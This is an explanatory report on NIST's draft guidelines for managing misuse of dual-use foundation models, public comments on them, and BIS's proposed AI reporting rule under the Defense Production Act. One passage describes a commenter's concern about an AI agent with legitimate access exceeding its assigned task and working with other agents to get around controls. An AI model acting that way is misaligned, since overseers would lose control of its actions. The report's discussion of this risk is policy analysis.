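In the first draft, NIST asked developers to describe each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it". Stanford HAI found this too vague and suggested specifying data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the settings for running the model) and evaluator models (models that grade the answers). NIST added the same five items, in the same order, to the second draft. This is one of the clearest cases of a comment changing the text, although NIST did not say where the items came from.

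NIST did not go as far as Stanford HAI wanted. A written description is often not enough to repeat a test, so Stanford HAI also wanted developers to release evaluation code and data where they could. It suggested that a company with secrets to protect could publish only the code that turns test questions into prompts. It also wanted developers to publish how much their test data overlapped with their training data. In both drafts, NIST told developers to measure this overlap but did not specifically tell them to publish the result.

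The 76-point difference also means a developer could badly underestimate a model by testing it with only one style of prompt. Stanford HAI wanted developers to treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. In the second draft, NIST told developers to get the best performance possible by adjusting prompts, adding software tools and fine-tuning the model.

Princeton CITP was concerned about AI agents, which can take a series of actions without a person directing each one. An agent that finds a software flaw, exploits it and adapts when a defense blocks it poses a different risk from a chatbot that writes about hacking. Princeton CITP wanted developers to test for such attacks and release their test environments so that others could compare models. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, asked NIST in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation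 Models* (2024) to address networks of agents, in which misuse could spread from one agent to the next.

NIST only partly covered AI agents. A new appendix on measurement includes tests in which an AI system attacks a server on its own, but NIST did not add agents to its list of key challenges.

CDT and Data & Society had also pointed out that developers often test a safe substitute for a dangerous task, and that it can be unclear what the result means. In the measurement appendix, NIST responded that an easier task is most informative when the model fails. A model that can't find a security flaw in a few lines of code is unlikely to find one in a large program. If the model does find the flaw, the developer learns much less and needs a harder test.

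Of the other two new appendices, one covers cyberattacks and the other covers chemical and biological weapons. The weapons appendix is 16 pages long, the same length as the section containing all seven objectives. In it, NIST suggested considering attackers ranging from an organized violent group to a lone actor with little expertise, and judging each by scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to use AI. It also suggested that government agencies supply some of these attacker profiles, since agencies have information about threats that companies lack. NIST wrote no appendix on sexual images, although it counted them as a harm already happening.

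### Independent testers and public accountability

CDT and Data & Society wanted red teams to include experts on the harm in question, not only technical experts. Specialists in complicated hacking might overlook a simple phishing email. Virus researchers might not think to check whether the model could help someone spread lies about an outbreak. The two groups also wanted testers to know the common tricks for getting around safeguards, many of which attackers can find online. They wanted the model tested as people would use it, with its filters and tools in place.

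NIST met some of these requests in the second draft. It added expertise and "diversity of perspectives" to the qualities developers should consider when choosing a red team, and suggested testing a model with and without its safeguards, and inside a larger product.

In the same passage, however, NIST weakened its advice on independence. In the first draft, it had told developers to rely on "external experts that are meaningfully independent" of them. In the second, it told them to choose testers for their ability to succeed at the task and to treat independence as one of several factors. A company could now follow the advice by using a team of its own employees, which BSA had wanted policies to accept.

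NIST also removed the first draft's advice that developers give their detailed records to recipients who are independent of the project and able to hold the company to account, "such as by disclosing risk management deficiencies publicly". In the second draft, developers share the details with other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain, "to advance the science of AI safety". NIST added a summary of possible deficiencies, but marked it "for internal use".

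This could matter if, for example, a company's red team ran out of time before a launch. Under the first draft, someone outside the company should have been able to find out and say so publicly, but under the second, the problem might appear only in an internal file. NIST kept its advice to publish transparency reports, but the company writes those itself.

In both drafts, NIST advised developers to offer outside researchers a safe harbor, a promise not to sue them or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Stanford HAI supported this but wanted the promise to be more specific. It said researchers should be able to appeal when a company accuses them of breaking its terms of service, and should know beforehand which terms do not apply to them and what evidence of good faith the company will accept. NIST did not add these details,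 so a cautious researcher might still avoid the most useful tests.

Stanford HAI and the Center for Data Innovation both asked for incident reporting. In its first draft, NIST had already advised developers to share verified reports of misuse with AI incident databases, and in the second it added other developers as possible recipients. Stanford HAI wanted a system more useful to regulators, and cited a federal advisory committee's recommendation to try out reporting of "adverse events", similar to how doctors report harmful side effects of drugs. Under NIST's guidelines, each company decides which events to report, so a regulator could not easily tell whether misuse was increasing or companies were just reporting more of it.

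### The second round of comments

Most of the comment period on the second draft fell after Trump revoked the order. CDT called the draft a "marked improvement" and welcomed the advice for other companies. The Center for AI Policy also praised that advice. The Institute for Security and Technology praised the objective on monitoring and responding to misuse.

Six months after signing the joint comment with Data & Society, CDT had changed its position on scope and wrote that a single document could not practically cover every type of risk. It thanked NIST for making the limits of the guidelines more explicit, although the first draft had been more specific about the excluded harms. CDT asked only that developers keep working on those harms, and pointed out that many of the same steps, such as testing before release and monitoring afterward, would help with them.

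CDT objected to relying only on a company's own experts. It wanted developers to consult independent experts when they list threats and design tests, to include them in red teams, and to let independent evaluators examine models before release. This would have restored some of what NIST had removed, but CDT asked for less than the first draft had advised, because it accepted that some work has to stay inside the company for security reasons. It also wanted NIST to mention social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how criminals behave.

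The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. It also asked NIST to extend incident reporting to security incidents. For example, if hackers copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, there would be no confirmed misuse to report, but other developers might urgently need to know how the hackers got in.

Two of the groups wanted changes to monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology drafted a new practice, 6.6, under which developers would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they initially missed and the safeguards that failed, and then improve their methods. The missed cases may be hard to study, since developers first have to learn of them some other way. CDT worried that developers would read users' conversations indiscriminately. It preferred methods that show the developer only anonymous,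 combined data, and one major developer had begun to use such methods. They could reveal a new pattern of misuse, but a developer would need some way to identify an account before blocking it.

The Institute for Security and Technology also wanted NIST to treat an AI model itself as a possible insider threat, a term NIST used for people, such as an employee who helps hackers steal a model. The institute had in mind an agent with legitimate access to a company's systems that goes beyond its assigned task, perhaps working with other agents to get around controls. It acknowledged that research on this was at an early stage. Under NIST's definition, misuse requires a person who intends harm, so the change would have widened the guidelines' scope. The Center for AI Policy suggested a separate document on misalignment and loss of control, which would have fit NIST's approach better.

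Neither CDT nor the Institute for Security and Technology mentioned the revocation. CDT praised NIST for basing its advice on evidence. The institute made a business case for following the guidelines, arguing that companies with good safety practices could avoid lawsuits, attract staff and investors, and compete better for government contracts. It conceded that this argument might not belong in a technical document.

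As evidence, it cited a report by the consulting firm Bain, which found that organizations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work as those without one. That is weak support for NIST's guidelines, because well-run companies may be better at both safety and making money. The argument about contracts was better suited to a new administration that wanted less regulation, since the government could reward safer products through its purchasing without passing a law. But that argument works only if agencies prefer those products.

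### No final version

NIST had not published a final version of the misuse guidelines by early December 2026, so the January 2025 draft is still the latest. Companies can use it, but NIST cited the now-revoked order as one reason for writing it. NIST also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which is a law, so the revocation alone did not prevent NIST from finishing the guidelines.

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025. According to the American National Standards Institute's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), CAISI is industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. By the fall of 2026, NIST was calling it CAISSI. The Trump administration had started calling AI "super intelligence," and NIST gave its general web page on AI that title.

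CAISI has since focused on measuring AI systems. Its draft AI 800-2, released on January 30, 2026, covers automated benchmarks, which are tests that a computer can run and grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: choosing what to test, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it for outside evaluators and deployers as well as developers, and one of its aims is to make evaluations reproducible, as Stanford HAI had wanted. But AI 800-2 ends with reporting, so it does not replace the misuse guidelines' advice on what a developer should do about a bad result.

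NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, introduces AI 800-3, which covers the statistics of benchmark scores. If a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions drawn at random from a much larger set, its accuracy on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 percent. A developer that ignored this uncertainty might conclude that a new model was more dangerous than an old one when the difference was only chance. NIST tried out its statistical method, which also estimates how hard each question is, on 22 models and three popular benchmarks.

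CAISI also took up AI agents, a topic that Princeton CITP and the Institute for Security and Technology had both raised. In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked the public how to measure and improve agents' security. It based the request on its powers under existing laws, so revoking an executive order would not remove the request's legal basis. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave CAISI further findings on how reliable agents are.

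The public may find it harder to trace the effect of these newer comments, because CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, although people could still request it under public records law. Stanford HAI's comment is public, which is the only reason readers can easily recognize its list of five items in the misuse guidelines.

In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, which the misuse guidelines also cover. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center.

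NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, on which the center asked for comments on November 24. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI system's help. In the second draft of the misuse guidelines, NIST had said that for many tasks, testing people and AI together was the only way to get a directly meaningful result.

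## Whether the Defense Production Act allows a reporting rule for AI developers

NIST could only advise developers on what to disclose, but BIS wanted to require some disclosure, so it needed authority from Congress. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required regular reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Critics replied that Congress wrote that law to secure military supplies, not to oversee the safety of software. BIS had the stronger legal argument because the Act's wording is broad, but the rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order, so no court ruled on it.

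### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the Act's three remaining parts. Title I lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and other financial help to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, including the power to demand information.

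Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. This power specifically includes gathering information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

In 1950, the Defense Production Act defined "national defense" as military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production to the definition in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001 (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). Critical infrastructure includes computer systems so important that their destruction would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. Congress has never added AI to the definition by name.

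### How BIS connected AI to defense

BIS set out its reasoning in the Federal Register, in six main steps:

1. **Defense manufacturers already use AI.** It helps aircraft and missile launchers maneuver, helps radar separate signals from noise, and helps security software respond to cyberattacks.
2. **They will need dual-use foundation models.** BIS expected these models to make equipment work in more environments, and other countries were already trying to build them into their own defenses.
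3. **The government must make sure that US models are available.** It therefore needs to know which companies are building them, plan to, or have the necessary hardware, so that it can decide whether to encourage development.
4. **The models must be reliable and secure.** An unpredictable model could cause a fatal accident, and an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. The government therefore needs test results and details of companies' cybersecurity.
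5. **Enemies may use the models too.** The government needs to know about dangerous abilities to decide whether the defense industry needs investment to counter them.
6. **AI is advancing.** BIS therefore needs an ongoing assessment to keep its information current, which means regular reports.

The connection to the Act is clearest for availability. If BIS learned that only one company planned to train a model suitable for military use, the government could consider paying for more capacity under Title III. The connection is weaker for some red-team results. BIS would learn little about what US industry can supply from a test showing that a chatbot helps people make a pathogen, though the government might respond by paying for more production of protective equipment. BIS probably asked for these results mainly because Biden's order required them.

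BIS would also have required reports based on computing power, whether or not a company did any defense work, so even a company that sold only consumer chatbots would have had to report if its model was large enough. BIS could argue that the military might want that model later, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any advanced technology.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS had already used section 705 for its mandatory survey of January 26, 2024, which went to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The survey covered the subjects in section 4.2(a) of the order. Under the proposed rule, companies that had answered the survey fully would have had to report only additions and changes.

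BIS regularly conducts surveys like this. The law firm Steptoe cites a recent one of the semiconductor industry. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote one of the fullest defenses of the rule's legality, reports in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that BIS assessed the AI industry itself in 1994.

Most BIS surveys cover topics such as employment, finances, supply chains and research spending, and some add a few industry-specific questions. Requesting information from AI companies was therefore not new, but questions about what an attacker could do with their models went well beyond the usual ones.

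### Production or safety oversight

Members of Congress objected long before BIS published its proposal. At a December 2023 hearing, Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent. She pointed out that he had used it for AI reports but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). The Washington Times (2024) reported that by March 2024 the House Oversight Committee was divided on whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

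In June 2024, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the Act was meant for wartime supplies and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo conceded that AI is "not tanks and missiles" but grouped it with semiconductors, satellites and drones as modern technology. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, rejected the comparison with semiconductors in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). It said the Act exists to remedy shortages of critical defense goods, and that there was no shortage of AI.

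Mehra, a Yale law student and a fellow at the Mercatus Center, explained this objection in more detail. Section 705 gives the president wide discretion, but only to gather information for administering the Act, and Mehra read the Act as a law about supplying essential goods and services. AI developers were not failing to supply anything, and Mehra noted that the AI market had brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order.

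The lack of a shortage is a weak objection to a study, since the government may need the study to find out whether a shortage is coming. It is a stronger objection to safety questions that have no clear bearing on supply.

Bullock replied that presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes other than military production, such as keeping natural gas flowing to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and stopping Chinese companies from acquiring stakes in US semiconductor firms. These examples support a broad reading of "national defense", but they involved powers other than section 705. Mehra thought some later uses were unlawful, including Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic and Biden's effort to speed up baby formula production. If Mehra is right about those cases, they don't help justify another broad use.

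Much of Mehra's criticism targeted the general goals of Biden's order, such as preventing discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, which BIS did not rely on in its proposal. Mehra also thought Trump could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, as long as the order had a concrete "nexus", or connection, to national defense, dealt with specific threats and met tangible defense needs. The nexus test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Bill Clinton issued under a different law. BIS's questions about cybersecurity would have a good chance of passing this test, but its open-ended request for "other information" about safety would be harder to defend.

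### A standing duty or a survey

In its comment to BIS, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) objected that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite". Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) pointed out that under BIS's existing regulations, nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey. Bullock acknowledged that earlier surveys had usually covered a limited period and ended in a written assessment. With regular reports, BIS could change its questions and its reasons for asking them.

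Unease about peacetime surveys under the Act predates the debate over AI reporting. After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. In 2021, the former federal judge Jamie Baker predicted that using section 705 on AI companies would be controversial, but called the authority "strong".

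The statute's text favors BIS on this point. Congress let the president require "reports" and do so "by regulation", which describes a recurring duty at least as well as a single questionnaire. BIS could also have sent the same companies a new survey every quarter, with much the same effect. The main practical difference is that a company BIS has not heard of would have had to report without being asked under the proposed rule, whereas with a survey it has no duty until BIS finds it.

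BIS made its proposal harder to defend by not limiting its questions to the topics it listed. OpenAI asked BIS to collect standardized information related to national security, and to use that information only to ensure the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Those limits would have reduced the burden on companies and kept the reports closer to the purpose of the Act.

### Whether Congress had to be more specific

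The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that only Congress could give Commerce the power to require these reports. Mehra connected this argument to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned limits on carbon emissions from power plants. Mehra cited three signs of AI's significance: the cost of preparing disclosures, possible delays to products, and the 694 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2024.

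The power that BIS claimed was fairly modest, even though AI is a major political question. As Steptoe noted, the rule would have let BIS collect information, but not order a company to make its model safer. BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which comes to $1 million at $200 an hour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the estimate was too low, but even ten times that amount would be far less than the billions of dollars at stake in the power plant case. Mehra also acknowledged that courts give presidents more freedom on national security.

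The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* created another difficulty for BIS. Courts had previously accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as *Chevron* deference, but they now decide for themselves what the law means. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers how this change affects BIS when it uses the broad term "national security" to justify restrictions on foreign parties. The reporting rule raises a similar problem, because a judge would not have had to accept BIS's view that safety tests on a chatbot concern "national defense".

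The Court also said in *Loper Bright* that Congress can leave agencies some flexibility by using words such as "appropriate". Section 705 contains that word and adds "in his discretion". The decision therefore matters more for whether AI safety counts as national defense than for how often BIS may ask for reports.

### Why a lawsuit was unlikely

Several of the commenters with the most at stake accepted BIS's authority or did not challenge it. SIIA (2024) recognized BIS's role under both the order and the Act, and objected to the quarterly schedule. The Chamber asked for annual reports. According to Bullock, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* supported the rule and its aim of keeping safe and reliable AI available for national defense.

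Bullock thought a lawsuit was unlikely because it would probably have to come from a company that the rule covered. The companies' silence is only weak evidence that the rule was lawful, because they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily and may not have wanted to sue the agency that controls their exports.

### What remained after the revocation

BIS cited the Act, Executive Order 14110, and Executive Order 13603 as authority for its proposal. President Barack Obama delegated many of the Act's powers to agencies through Executive Order 13603 in 2012. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the instruction to collect reports from AI developers but did not change the Act. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, August 2026) still described the power to demand information and the 2012 delegations as current.

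Commerce could therefore survey AI developers again, or propose another reporting rule, without a new executive order. It still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War (the Defense Department) would survey about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing. The answers AI companies gave in 2024 also remain protected, because the Act itself forbids the government to publish confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense.

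### Later proposals to use the Act for AI

The Trump administration considered a much more forceful use of the Act in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of its AI. The Associated Press reported that officials warned they might invoke the Act to use the company's products without its approval, which some experts said would be unprecedented. Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to federal court, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

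That spring, the administration considered reviewing the most capable models before their release. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the Act was an unlikely basis for requiring such reviews. They thought Congress had intended the information power to have only a minor role, such as finding weak points in supply chains. Their argument is stronger against forcing a company to hand over a model than against asking for a report on one, since section 705 mentions reports and records but not product testing.

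The government then used other tools. The Brennan Center reports that Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to submit models for classified testing. On June 12, 2026, Commerce used export control law to restrict the distribution of one model, according to the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office.

### Renewal in 2025 and 2026

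Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Section 705, which grants the power to demand information, is not one of the four exempt provisions, so it also expires without renewal.

The Act lapsed after September 30, 2025. Congress revived it in November until January 30, 2026, then extended it in December to September 30, 2026. According to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), the expiration date had moved to December by September 18. At that time, Trump said the Act and other existing laws could already rein in AI threats, while experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on the most advanced models.

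A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing a request for information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still small for a company that can afford to train one of the largest models. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology that would consider AI, among other fields.

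Some critics would rather narrow the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to turn a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The House bill would expand that definition again to cover public health emergencies. Congress could end the dispute over AI reports by stating in the Act whether section 705 covers them.

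## What developers and cluster owners would report, and how often

Under BIS's proposed rule, companies would report in two stages. A company with a large enough training run or computing cluster would first email BIS a short notice each quarter, and BIS would then send back detailed questions. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the companies the agency had in mind as the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers. Trade associations mostly wanted fewer reports and narrower questions. AI safety groups wanted faster notice of surprises and a way to check what companies reported.

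### The two triggers

Under the text in the Federal Register, a company would have to send a notice if it was doing either of two things or planned to within six months:

1. Training any AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

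The reporting duty would apply to "covered U.S. persons", a term that includes individuals, universities, companies, the foreign branches of US companies, and anyone located in the United States.

The first trigger applies to any AI model, so a developer would not have to decide whether its model was a dual-use foundation model under the order before notifying BIS. But nearly all the questions BIS listed concern dual-use foundation models. A company that trained a very large model only on weather data would have to notify BIS and might then have little to report.

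BIS kept most of the thresholds that Biden had set in the executive order, with a few changes.

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
| Network links | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
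| Cluster's location | A single data center | No such condition |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the new network speed threshold is higher, so fewer clusters would qualify. A cluster with links of 200 gigabits per second would be exempt no matter how many chips it had. Dropping the single data center requirement would make more clusters qualify. The machines only have to be "transitively connected", meaning that A counts as connected to C if both have fast links to B, so two neighboring buildings with fast enough links between them could count as one cluster.

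"Without sparsity" means that BIS wanted a chip's speed without the gain some chips get from skipping multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise a speed that assumes half of certain numbers are zeros, which doubles the figure. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, a developer could count this as one operation, report a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations as 6 × 10²⁵, and stay below the threshold.

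### How large a cluster at the threshold is

At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the threshold would take about 11.6 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a large run may achieve only about 40 percent of that speed and take about 29 days.

The number of chips depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Chips work faster at lower precision but make larger rounding errors. By Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity, a cluster would reach the threshold with roughly these numbers of chips:

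| Nvidia chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| H100, in wide use when BIS proposed the rule | 101,000 | 51,000 |
| B200, from the next generation | 44,000 | 22,000 |

BIS did not specify a numerical precision. A company with 75,000 H100s would be below the threshold at 16 bits and well above it at 8 bits. Because BIS wrote of a "theoretical maximum", the company would probably have to use the higher, 8-bit figure, but BIS could have made this clear with a sentence in the rule.

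The table also shows how quickly newer chips bring smaller installations over the threshold. A company needs fewer than half as many B200s as H100s to cross it, so replacing its chips could put it over without adding a building.

### From notice to answers

Notices would be due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each would cover the following six months, so the April notice would include everything planned until October 15.

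Suppose a company plans a large training run for August and notifies BIS on April 15. BIS has no deadline for sending its questions. If they arrive on May 1, the company has 30 calendar days, until May 31, to answer. If BIS decides on June 10 that the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit. BIS can keep sending the answers back until they are complete. If BIS asks for clarification on July 1, the company has seven days to reply, though it can request an extension. The next notice is due on July 15.

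A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters. If it last reported any activity in April 2025, it would send confirmations from July 2025 through January 2027 and could then stop until it had something new to report.

This works well for a training run, which ends, but a cluster can stay in use for years. BIS was unclear about what a cluster's owner would have to do over that time. The trigger covers acquiring or coming into possession of a cluster, which suggests a single event. But in its explanation, BIS said companies would keep reporting for as long as they met the reporting requirements. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether owners had to report the same cluster again. CCIA proposed that they simply affirm that it was still operating. BIS had already promised a simple notification for companies with no changes, so it could have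 adopted CCIA's proposal without losing any information.

CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear and wanted a list of activities that did not count as one. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning. For example, a developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the initial training and another 5 × 10²⁵ to teach the model to solve problems by trial and error. The rule did not specify whether to add these amounts, which exceed the threshold only when combined.

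### What BIS would ask

BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics: training activities and how the company protects them; who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the weights are protected; red-team results and related safety measures; and anything else about safety, reliability or national security.

None of the four topics covers computing clusters, although Biden had told Commerce to collect each cluster's location and total computing power. MIRI (2024) suggested adding clusters as a fifth topic. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have asked about clusters anyway, but a cloud company that owned a cluster and trained no models could not have learned from the rule what it would have to disclose.

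METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) identifies a similar gap in the red-teaming topic. In its explanation of the rule, BIS repeated the four dangers that Biden's order had listed, from biological weapons to self-replication, but it left them out of the regulation. METR wanted BIS to add them, along with a reference to NIST's draft misuse guidelines. BIS had also asked about measures "to improve performance" on red-team tests. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety", since a model that performs better on a test of how well it helps people make a biological weapon is more dangerous.

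Supporters of the rule proposed many more questions. METR proposed specific benchmarks for biology and hacking, and asked for the results of studies comparing people's performance with and without a model. MIRI wanted to know how much power each cluster used, what share of its time went to training, how the company vetted employees, and who could order a shutdown. It cited a fire at a French data center where cutting the electricity took three hours because the site had no universal switch.

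SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) warns that BIS could collect more data than it could use. SIIA wanted BIS to ask only questions critical to national security and to let companies explain their answers. For example, a company may put some safeguards in the model and others in the product built on it, so a question about the model alone could make the company look careless. SIIA also thought the questions should reflect that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release.

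CCIA wanted BIS to write the standard questionnaire through an open consultation and consult again before changing it. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, also asked BIS to describe the required information more clearly. But in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe AI, praised BIS's freedom to change its questions because a fixed list would soon go out of date. BIS could have satisfied both sides fairly well by publishing a core list and reserving a few questions for new developments.

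On the question about ownership, the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) points out that volunteers in several countries may develop an open model together, with no clear owner. The Center feared that reporting duties would discourage them. Few such groups could have afforded a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so the immediate risk was small. A company was more likely to train a model that large and publish its weights, and BIS could hardly expect it to list everyone who had downloaded them.

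### How often to report

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Its estimate of 5,000 hours of work a year comes to about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or about 83 hours per quarterly report.

The Chamber called 333 hours the maximum per company, but it is the minimum if the total is right. With five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours. The Chamber said its members thought BIS had underestimated the work, because a report would involve the people who run the computers, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. CCIA and SIIA also thought the estimate was too low, but none of the three offered its own figure. The Center for AI Policy replied that the cost would be minimal compared with the cost of developing such models, which is hard to dispute. The better argument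 for fewer reports is that they take up the time of a company's safety and security specialists, who may be in shorter supply than money.

The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports every six months. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for semiannual reports and more time to respond.

Annual notices would leave about half of each year uncovered unless companies reported plans more than six months ahead. A notice in January that covered the next six months would include plans only until mid-July. If the company decided in March to start a training run in August, the run could be over by September, and BIS would first learn of it the following January. With semiannual notices, each six-month period would start when the previous one ended, and BIS would miss only plans that changed between notices.

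But plans change often, and BIS would miss some runs under its own schedule too. A company that decided on April 20 to start a 29-day run on May 1 would finish it by the end of May, six weeks before its next notice was due. MIRI therefore wanted companies to report unplanned runs promptly, such as within one business week. It thought this would also remove a temptation to start risky runs just after a quarterly notice. MIRI supported quarterly notices and thought intervals longer than six months would be too long. It also suggested tying the interval to the typical length of large training runs.

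Other groups were more concerned about unexpected abilities than about unplanned runs. The Future of Life Institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked for notice within one week of a company discovering an unforeseen dangerous capability. Palisade Research, which studies AI's security risks, wanted notice within five days of a major improvement that posed an imminent security risk. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for reports outside the regular schedule to catch sudden breakthroughs.

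Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information at critical moments. It cited news reports that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. Encode Justice calculated that, under the quarterly schedule, BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months.

| Commenter | Regular reports | Between regular reports |
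|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Annual | |
| CCIA and SIIA | Semiannual or annual | |
| Anthropic | Semiannual | |
| MIRI | Quarterly | Unplanned runs, for example within one business week |
| Chaudhry | Quarterly, with more detail | Unforeseen dangerous capabilities, within one week |
| Palisade Research | No change requested | Major capability jumps with imminent security risks, within five days |
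| Encode Justice | Quarterly | At BIS's request, in the two weeks before or after a large run starts and before a release |

The two sides' positions were closer than the table suggests. Semiannual reports with prompt notice of surprises would have required less routine work from companies than BIS's schedule, and BIS would have learned sooner about the events that mattered most. The main difficulty would have been defining a surprise. A new model is usually better than its predecessor at many things, and a company worried about penalties might report every improvement, or argue that it had expected all of them.

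### Training compute as a measure of risk

The Center for Data Innovation called computing power a poor measure of risk, since a very large model might be harmless and a smaller one dangerous. It wanted BIS to set thresholds for performance instead. NIST had taken a somewhat similar approach in its misuse guidelines, where it told developers to assess a model's capabilities.

MIRI largely agreed about the weaknesses. It cited research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the trend continued, then after three halvings, in October 2026, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had needed 10²⁶ in October 2024. That is far below the threshold. Fine-tuning and added software tools can also improve a model without much more training. So can giving it more computing time for each answer, as OpenAI had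 recently done with its o1 model.

MIRI still thought training compute was the best measure available, and the Center for AI Policy supported it as an interim measure. Compute is better suited to deciding who had to send a notice, because BIS wanted to hear about training runs before there was a model to test. A performance threshold would make more sense at the second stage, when BIS could use test results to decide who got the long list of questions.

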